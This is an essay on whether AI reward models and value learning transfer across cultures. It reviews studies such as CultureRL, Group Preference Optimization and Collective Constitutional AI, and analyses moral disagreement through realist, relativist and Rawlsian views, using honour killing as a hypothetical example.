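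They tested the models on new people from the same countries. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and an older general model was right 58.6% on average. Ordinary training on each country's choices raised this to 62.1%, and the best version of their method raised it to 63.4%. Tülu 3, a stronger general model, gained almost nothing, scoring 62.6% without any adjustment and 63.0% with the best method.

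Overall accuracy does not show how well the models predict distinctive preferences. Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on just the test choices that the older general model had got wrong. Ordinary training got 27.4% of these right, and their best method got 28.7%. So the country models still agreed with the general model in more than 70% of cases where a person from that country disagreed with it. Training only on the disagreements raised accuracy on these choices to 63.0%, but the resulting models got only 46.9% of all choices right, which is worse than guessing.

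Some of those disagreements are careless ratings that no model should copy, so the method gives less weight to choices that look very unlikely. But a choice based on a conviction that is common in Chile and rare elsewhere would look just as unlikely. As with partial pooling, the method may work worst for people who differ most from everyone else. The data were also entirely in English, and Oh and colleagues warn against assuming the results hold for preferences expressed in Spanish or Hebrew.

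### Rewards built from survey answers

Developers can also build rewards from existing surveys, without collecting choices. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) selected 62 questions from the World Values Survey whose most common answer differed between countries. They turned each country's most common answers into statements, such as that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, and grouped the statements by subject into eight clusters.

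During training, a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, answers a question on behalf of a country. The software finds the cluster closest to the question, and GPT-4o mini compares the answer with that country's statements. An answer scores +1 if it supports at least one statement and contradicts none, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive. The model learns to write higher-scoring answers.

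The researchers trained and tested it on nine countries: Argentina, Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Germany, Iraq, South Korea, Turkey and the United States. They scored how closely the model's distribution of answers matched each country's in the World Values Survey, where 100 is a perfect match. The average score was 72.5 before training, 79.5 after ordinary training on example answers and 82.8 with CultureRL. This is a weak test, because the rewards came from the same survey. A more independent test is detecting offensive or biased language in each country's main language. The average score on this test rose from 41.2 to 48.2, but most of the gain came from China, Iraq and Turkey, and the score for Bangladesh fell slightly.

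In every country except Iraq, one model trained on all nine countries matched the survey better than separate models did. Pooling countries can evidently help when the rewards still depend on the country, unlike in the example of the woman and her brother.

The method's main weakness is that it turns the most common answer into a norm. If 55% of a country agrees with a statement, an answer that expresses the other 45%'s view earns −1, the same as if everybody rejected it. In one of the researchers' examples, the question was whether someone who has completely cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care or funeral. The model trained for Iraq answered yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. The conventionally trained model discussed how conflicted such a person might feel. Zhao, Li and colleagues present the first answer as better because it is closer to the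 dominant values. But an Iraqi who has broken with his family already knows what most people around him think, and may be asking because he has reasons to disagree.

Another approach is to have the reward model write out local criteria before it evaluates an answer, as in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025). People from the country could then at least read and correct the criteria.

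### A test on countries left out of training

Most of these tests can't measure transfer to a new population. Oh and colleagues held out individual people from training, but not whole countries, and CultureRL was tested on the same nine countries it was trained on. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models on cultural norms, likewise restricts one of its main tests to cultural groups in the training data.

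Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, left whole countries out of training. They used 2,554 survey questions that people in 14 countries had answered, and trained a small add-on to a language model on some of the countries. In each round of training, the add-on is given one country's answers to some of the questions and has to predict that country's answers to the others. It can then predict a new country's answers from only a few examples, without further training.

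With 15 or 20 examples from an unseen country, it predicted that country's other answers more accurately than any alternative tested, beating the second-best method by 8.4% on average. The alternatives included naming the country in the prompt and training a separate reward model on the same examples. For Nigeria, fewer than ten examples were enough to improve the predictions. This supports the argument for partial pooling.

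The test was easier than the problem a chat assistant's developer faces. The add-on predicted national percentages on multiple-choice questions in English, and its training may have included other countries' answers to the same questions. It also needed some answers from the new country. None of these studies showed that a reward model fitted to some countries can evaluate open-ended advice for a country that supplied no data.

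### Asking the public for principles

Choices between answers show what people prefer but not why. Developers can instead ask people to state the rules an assistant should follow. This builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a language model helps train itself by judging answers against a written list of principles called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the choices of anonymous crowdworkers.

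In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used input from about 1,000 Americans to write principles for an AI model. As *C3AI* (2025) describes the process, participants proposed guidelines for an AI system's behaviour and voted on them. The researchers selected guidelines based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, this model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

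*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also notes that the principles most participants choose would govern everyone. Pooling raters creates the same problem, but an outvoted user can at least read a written principle and object to it. A person in Indonesia could mark the principles she rejects on the American list, which she can't do with the scores inside a reward model. *C3AI* notes that researchers had yet to investigate how closely models trained on a constitution follow each of its principles.

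General principles may also hide disagreements that appear only in particular cases. People in two countries could both vote for "be respectful" and still disagree about whether it is respectful to contradict a user's father. PRISM offers some evidence of this. Before their conversations, participants wrote instructions for an ideal assistant, which shared themes such as factuality and avoiding harm. They also rated how important various qualities were to them, but these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. Kirk and colleagues say the task's design may partly explain this weak correlation.

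Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed Moral Graph Elicitation in 2024 as a way to collect people's reasons in particular situations. A chatbot interviews each participant about a hard case, such as a girl who is considering an abortion and wants advice, and helps them put into words what they think an adviser should pay attention to. Other participants then judge which of two considerations is wiser in that situation. Their judgments form a graph with links from each consideration to the ones participants judged wiser.

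The researchers found a good deal of convergence among Americans, even on divisive topics, but left open whether the same would happen in other countries. Americans who disagree about abortion may still share ideas about what makes advice wise, such as helping the girl reach her own decision. People elsewhere might think it wiser to involve her parents. If so, people in each country could converge on a different answer, and a graph from one country would be a poor guide to another.

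For its 2025 collective alignment survey, OpenAI had about 1,000 people from several countries rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their rankings. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It reported broad agreement and revised the document on some points where people disagreed with it. But a sample of that size includes few people from each country, so there could easily be broad agreement overall and strong disagreement in one country.

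It is unclear whether anyone has repeated either of the American exercises in another country with the same method. A repeat would be most informative if people in the second country first produced their own principles or graph and then voted on the American ones. If they produced different principles but readily accepted the American ones, the difference would mostly be in what came to mind first. If they rejected the American principles, translating a constitution written by Americans would not be enough to make it suitable for that country.

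## The argument from variation to a limit on learning

People in different societies often judge the same act differently, and it is tempting to infer that a system can't learn values for everybody from one society's answers. Set out in steps, the inference is:

1. Populations differ in their moral judgments even when they agree on the facts.
2. A model fitted to one population reproduces that population's judgments.
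3. In another population, the system ought to follow different judgments.
4. So values learned from one population are inadequate elsewhere.

The premises support the conclusion only for questions on which the two populations differ. "Inadequate" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the learned values fail to predict people's judgments, fail to capture what is right, or lack legitimacy. If it concerns prediction, the argument needs neither premise 3 nor the condition that people agree on the facts. A model fitted to Americans will mispredict the Yali whether the Yali refuse sacrifices because they are stricter about killing or because they expect revenge. The condition about facts matters if we want to know whether the model has learned the wrong values or only has wrong information about the situation.

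### Explaining disagreement away

Philosophers have long argued about premise 1 because it bears on moral realism, the view that moral questions have objective answers that people can discover by careful inquiry. If realism is true, we might expect people's moral views to converge as they inquire. Many realists therefore try to show that lasting disagreements don't come from different basic values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* calls these attempts "defusing explanations", a term from John Doris and Alexandra Plakias.

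The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes several explanations for moral disagreement. One society may accept polygamy and another condemn it because their conditions differ, although both hold the same basic principles. People may disagree about the death penalty because they have different beliefs about its effects. Self-interest may lead people to resist views that would condemn the way they live, and some people may never have thought about the question systematically.

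Differences in conditions or factual beliefs are differences in x, the description of the case. If all moral disagreement came from these differences, a developer could learn the weights from any population and would only need to describe each case correctly.

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a disagreement that factual beliefs couldn't explain. In a 1954 study, he reported that children among the Hopi, a Native American people, caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived long. One Hopi informant told him that nobody objected, though many other Americans would have. Brandt checked whether the Hopi believed that animals feel no pain or that they are rewarded after death for their suffering. He found neither belief and concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude.

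Michele Moody-Adams objected in 1997 that every practice has a meaning peculiar to its culture, so we can't be certain that people from two cultures are judging the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that careful observation and interviews can give us good reason to think that a disagreement is real. It adds that if observation and interviews couldn't do this, realists would have no better evidence for hidden agreement than their opponents have for disagreement.

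Even if Moody-Adams's objection is correct, it wouldn't help a developer. If we can't tell whether two groups are judging the same thing, we can't describe cases in terms that suit both, and we should expect a model fitted to one group to transfer badly to the other.

Interpreters can also make the opposite mistake. Lillehammer (2023) notes in *Moral and Political Philosophy* that they sometimes assume the people they study are reasonable or good, because this makes those people easier to predict or less offensive to outsiders. Such an interpreter may find shared values partly because she assumed them.

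### Disagreements about honour, framing and omissions

Doris and Plakias argue that the usual explanations also don't account for why white southerners in the United States are more accepting of violence in response to insults than white northerners. Southerners don't seem to be favouring their own interests, since southern employers wrote sympathetically to a stranger who said he had killed a man in a fight over honour. Northerners and southerners agree on facts such as whether "asshole" is an insult. There is also no evidence, apart from the attitudes in dispute, that southerners are less rational.

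The claim about facts is the least convincing of these, because insulted southerners were also more likely to think that their reputation had suffered. People who agree that a man has been insulted can still disagree about how much ignoring the insult will harm him.

Fraser and Hauser (2010) raise a different objection. They accept that northerners and southerners disapprove of such violence to different degrees, but deny that this is a real moral disagreement. They think the rural Maya, who did not judge harmful acts to be worse than harmful omissions, are a better example. In the formula for group judgments, they treat a weight of zero as a disagreement, but not a larger or smaller weight.

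A developer can't ignore differences of degree, because they can also reverse verdicts. The Maya result might also be explained without a moral difference, if the villagers pictured neighbours while city dwellers pictured strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless describes the Maya study as a compelling example of a cultural difference in moral judgment, and finds Fraser and Hauser's reading of the honour data unconvincing.

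Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, describes another example that Doris and his colleagues use, from unpublished research. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. If the authorities don't punish someone immediately, people will riot and many will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man.

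The American students tended to say that the authorities had not done the right thing, while the Chinese students tended to say that they had, and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups did not differ significantly on factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

Fitzpatrick suggests that both groups value individual liberty and community harmony but trade them off differently. This might make the disagreement less of a problem for realism, although *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation, criticises the similar defence that people who disagree in such cases share the same moral values. But shared values wouldn't solve the problem of transfer, because a model with the American trade-off would give the wrong verdict for most of the Chinese students even if it included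 every value they hold.

Premise 1 is probably true of some questions, but nobody knows how many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most researchers who documented moral diversity weren't studying whether it would persist under ideal conditions. Philosophers also disagree about what would count as ideal, such as whether emotions distort or improve moral judgment.

### Learning principles and reasons

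Premise 2 fits a model like Delphi, which predicts annotators' verdicts. It is a worse fit for a system that learns the principles behind the verdicts, because one principle can require different acts in different places.

Suppose everyone in a dataset drives on the left. Their behaviour doesn't show whether they follow the principle "drive on the left" or "drive on the side that other people use". A developer could find out by asking them how they would drive in France. Similarly, Americans might say that a guest in Sri Lanka shouldn't eat with her left hand if this would offend her hosts. A system that learned from Americans that guests shouldn't offend their hosts, and learned about Sri Lankan manners from another source, could give a good answer there. So one population's judgments may be enough when its members think that the right act depends on local custom.

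But Americans don't think this about everything. Few would say that a guest should help her hosts kill a relative because it is the custom.

A developer could also collect people's reasons, as researchers do when they build moral graphs. But people can only give reasons that occur to them. Americans would be unlikely to mention an offence against the earth deity, which mattered to some Igbo communities when they judged accidental killings. If someone told them about it, most would probably call it a false belief rather than a reason. One group's reasons therefore can't show which other considerations matter to people elsewhere.

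### Learning what people would endorse on reflection

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers a system that does what a person would want if she were rational and informed. Such a system would avoid many mistakes that come from ignorance or poor reasoning. However, we can't observe what she would want under those conditions, so the developer has to decide how to correct her actual preferences. Gabriel also cites David Hume's view that a person who has full information and chooses the best means to her ends could still have any end, including harming others. Some philosophers think reason also rules out bad ends, but they disagree about which ones.

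Reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls proposed, is more demanding. As Fitzpatrick describes it, a person starts with moral judgments that she holds with some confidence and that don't come from anger or self-interest. She then looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises one or both, depending on how committed she is to each and on what would make her beliefs most coherent. She also takes into account scientific and philosophical beliefs, rival moral systems and the arguments for them.

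Fitzpatrick argues that most people rarely do this. In a psychological model by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, people absorb their group's norms automatically and judge by them without being able to state them. Disagreements such as the one between northerners and southerners may therefore involve intuitions that people haven't examined. Fitzpatrick concludes that realists can reasonably hope that reflection would resolve these disagreements. If reflection led everyone to the same values, a learner could start from any population's judgments and reach values that people everywhere would endorse. Premise 2 would be false of such a learner.

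But reflection might lead people to different values. Suppose two people each believe that someone who has harmed no one should not be killed, and also that a family may kill a daughter to restore its honour. They notice the conflict, and each gives up the belief they hold less strongly, which may be a different belief for each of them.

| Person from | Commitment to the principle | Commitment to the judgment about honour | Belief given up |
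|---|---|---|---|
| Source population | 9 | 2 | The judgment |
| Target population | 4 | 7 | The principle |

Both people have removed the contradiction, but they now disagree. New information might bring them back into agreement, for instance if the person from the target population learned that many accusations are false. Otherwise the result depends on the strength of their initial commitments, which may differ between populations. For Doris and Plakias, the central problem is that one method might lead people in different cultures to different conclusions that are equally acceptable by its standards.

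Data from one group can't show whether reflection would make different societies' moral views converge. Even if a thousand Americans reflected for a year and all agreed, we would know only where reflection leads people who start with American views. We need several groups, just as we do to estimate how much groups differ. Researchers could ask people in different societies to reflect on the same information and arguments, and measure whether the differences between the societies shrink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* says that convergence doesn't seem to require complete unanimity, although it suggests that only minimal dissent should remain under ideal conditions.

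### A majority that endorses killing for honour

Premise 3 is about what a system ought to do, so a survey of what people believe can't establish it. Gabriel argues more generally that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people may be mistaken.

In an invented target population, 60% of people think a family may kill a daughter who has had sex outside marriage, much like the Afghan and Iraqi Muslims in Pew's survey. The minority who reject the practice include women endangered by it. A young man asks an assistant whether he should help his uncles kill his sister. A model fitted to a source population that condemns these killings would answer no, while a system that follows the target population's majority would answer that he may.

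His sister may ask the assistant whether it is safe to go home. A model fitted to the source population might wrongly predict that her uncles will be angry for a while and then forgive her, and she could be killed as a result. The limit on prediction therefore matters on any view of morality, because people who think the killing is wrong everywhere need an accurate prediction of what the uncles will do as much as anyone else.

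### If one side is mistaken

A realist can say that the majority is wrong about the killing. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, Enoch argues that disagreement about which acts are right or wrong does not undermine realism. Opponents often cite John Mackie, whom many philosophers read as arguing that the best explanation of moral disagreement is that there are no moral facts. If the realist is right and the killing is wrong, premise 3 is false in this case, and the assistant should tell the brother no.

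Realism doesn't imply that the source population is right, though. If a company fitted its model to the population that endorses honour killing, the model would give wrong answers even in that population. The limit on learning what is right would then come from mistakes in the data rather than from using the model elsewhere, and variation would only be a sign of those mistakes.

Suppose that every question has one correct answer, yes or no, and that two populations disagree on a share d of the questions. On each disputed question, exactly one population is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least d. At least one population is therefore wrong on d/2 or more of the questions. If they disagree on 30%, one of them is wrong on at least 15%. This calculation doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong on questions where they agree.

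Realists also don't have to dismiss honour entirely. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* describes honour as a system of norms that regulates contests for prestige, and argues that these norms differ radically from liberal ones but are morally plausible in some contexts. This supports pluralism, the view that there is more than one genuine kind of value. A pluralist could accept that honour gives a man a reason to answer a rival's challenge, but no reason to kill his sister. If so, a source population that gives honour no weight has missed a genuine value, and a model fitted to it may give poor advice about challenges and apologies even to that population's own members.

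A realist can also accept a limit on legitimacy, because knowing the right answer doesn't by itself give a company authority over people in another country.

### If correctness depends on the group

Relativists think that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a group or person. On a simple version, calling an act right means that one's group permits it. The uncles' claim that they may kill their niece would then be true, and so would the source population's claim that they may not.

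This view gives premise 3 its best support. The limit on learning what is right still holds, because a model's answers could be correct in the source population and incorrect in the target, even about the same act in the same circumstances. But the view is unclear about which group counts. The sister belongs to a family, a village, a religion and a country, and these groups may have different standards. A society's standards may also differ from the majority's verdict. For example, most people might approve of the killing while accepting a rule against punishing anyone based on rumour. An assistant that copied the majority could then be wrong by the society's own standards.

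Even if the killing is permissible by local standards, it doesn't follow that the assistant should help. *How to be a relativist* distinguishes tolerant from intolerant relativism. Intolerant relativists agree that norms are relative, but think we are sometimes entitled to hold people to norms that don't bind them. Such a relativist could accept that the uncles aren't breaking any of their own norms and still build an assistant that refuses to help them. To reach premise 3, a relativist has to add that outsiders should defer to local norms. The limit on legitimacy depends on a similar additional claim about when outsiders may impose their standards.

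The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another version, assessor relativism, on which the truth of a claim depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. The claim that the killing is permissible is false when the developer assesses it and true when the uncles do, no matter who makes it. The developer can't treat the majority's view as correct just because it is local, since she has to assess it by her own standards.

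Some arguments for relativism start from how we interpret one another. Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street rely on the principle that, within limits, we should interpret people so that as many of their beliefs as possible are true. Two groups that call different acts "wrong" may then mean different things by the word. Dogramaci (2021) criticises these arguments and defends realism. The arguments also have an implausible consequence if they imply that the sister and her uncles don't really disagree about whether the uncles may kill her.

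### Principles that people with different values could accept

Gabriel doubts that any existing moral theory contains the whole truth. He adds that even if somebody found the true theory, they probably couldn't persuade everyone with evidence and argument, so building it into powerful systems would impose it on people who disagree. He therefore looks for fair principles that people with different values can accept. One possibility is what Rawls calls an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons.

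A society might reach such a consensus on its own principles of justice and expect AI systems to follow them. Gabriel thinks this can work, but he argues that developers may have to build in constraints when a practice is oppressive or harmful to human life, even if it has widespread support. He also notes that a global technology may be hard to divide up by country. So he rejects premise 3 as a general rule and considers three ways to find principles with wider support.

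One approach is to start from human rights. Their supporters argue that most people accept some protection from physical violence, and that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer justifications for it. An assistant that respected this right would refuse to help the uncles. However, people might agree about the right but disagree about its exceptions, as with the ban on murder. Gabriel raises a similar worry about ethical guidelines for AI. A review of 84 documents found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but interpreted them in substantially different ways. It also found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

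Rights are also difficult to learn as weights. In a model that adds up weighted features, other features can outweigh any right if their total is large enough, but many philosophers think some rights should hold whatever the benefits of violating them. Gabriel says it may be difficult to guarantee that a system will respect rights if it learns and decides mainly by maximising something.

Another method is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. Someone who might turn out to be the sister has a strong reason to reject a rule that would let her relatives kill her. She can't appeal to family honour to outweigh that reason, because she doesn't know whether she believes in it.

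The uncles might object that this method ignores the family ties that matter most to them. Lillehammer says that the idea of morality as a rational agreement has its main roots in early modern Europe and doesn't obviously fit people who regard their ties to others as given rather than chosen. This is a good objection to the claim that the method is culturally neutral, but a weak defence of the killing, because the rule also applies to the sister. In one version of the theory that Lillehammer describes, morality consists of principles that nobody looking for shared principles could reasonably reject. The sister could reasonably reject a rule that permits the killing, because she would lose her life under it, whereas the uncles would lose standing under a rule that forbids it.

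The remaining method is to combine individual opinions. A simple vote would not protect the sister, since 60% permit the killing, and Gabriel notes that counting everyone's preferences about other people's conduct can restrict those people's freedom. Giving extra weight to the women at risk might not help either, because some of them may say that the killings are justified. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's argument that people with few opportunities may come to accept deprivation.

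On Gabriel's approach, the assistant should follow principles that the people affected could accept, which may match neither population's judgments. The brother gets the same answer as he would from the model fitted to the source population, but the limit on legitimacy remains because nobody in his country had any say in that model. Gabriel's approach doesn't settle the limit on what is right, because people can agree on fair principles without agreeing on which moral theory is true.

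*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that a global consensus has real value only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion. One reason is that the principles are legitimate only if people have a right to speak about and influence them. Another is that no individual has a monopoly on the truth. A company that consulted only the heads of families in the honour population would not meet this standard. It would also have to hear from the women in danger and make sure they could speak safely.

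People might well agree to leave other questions to local custom or to the individual. One example is whether a woman may refuse to lend her brother money, since neither answer is likely to threaten anyone's basic rights. Premise 3 is much more plausible in such cases, and a developer who has answers only from the source population doesn't know which local judgments the assistant should take into account.
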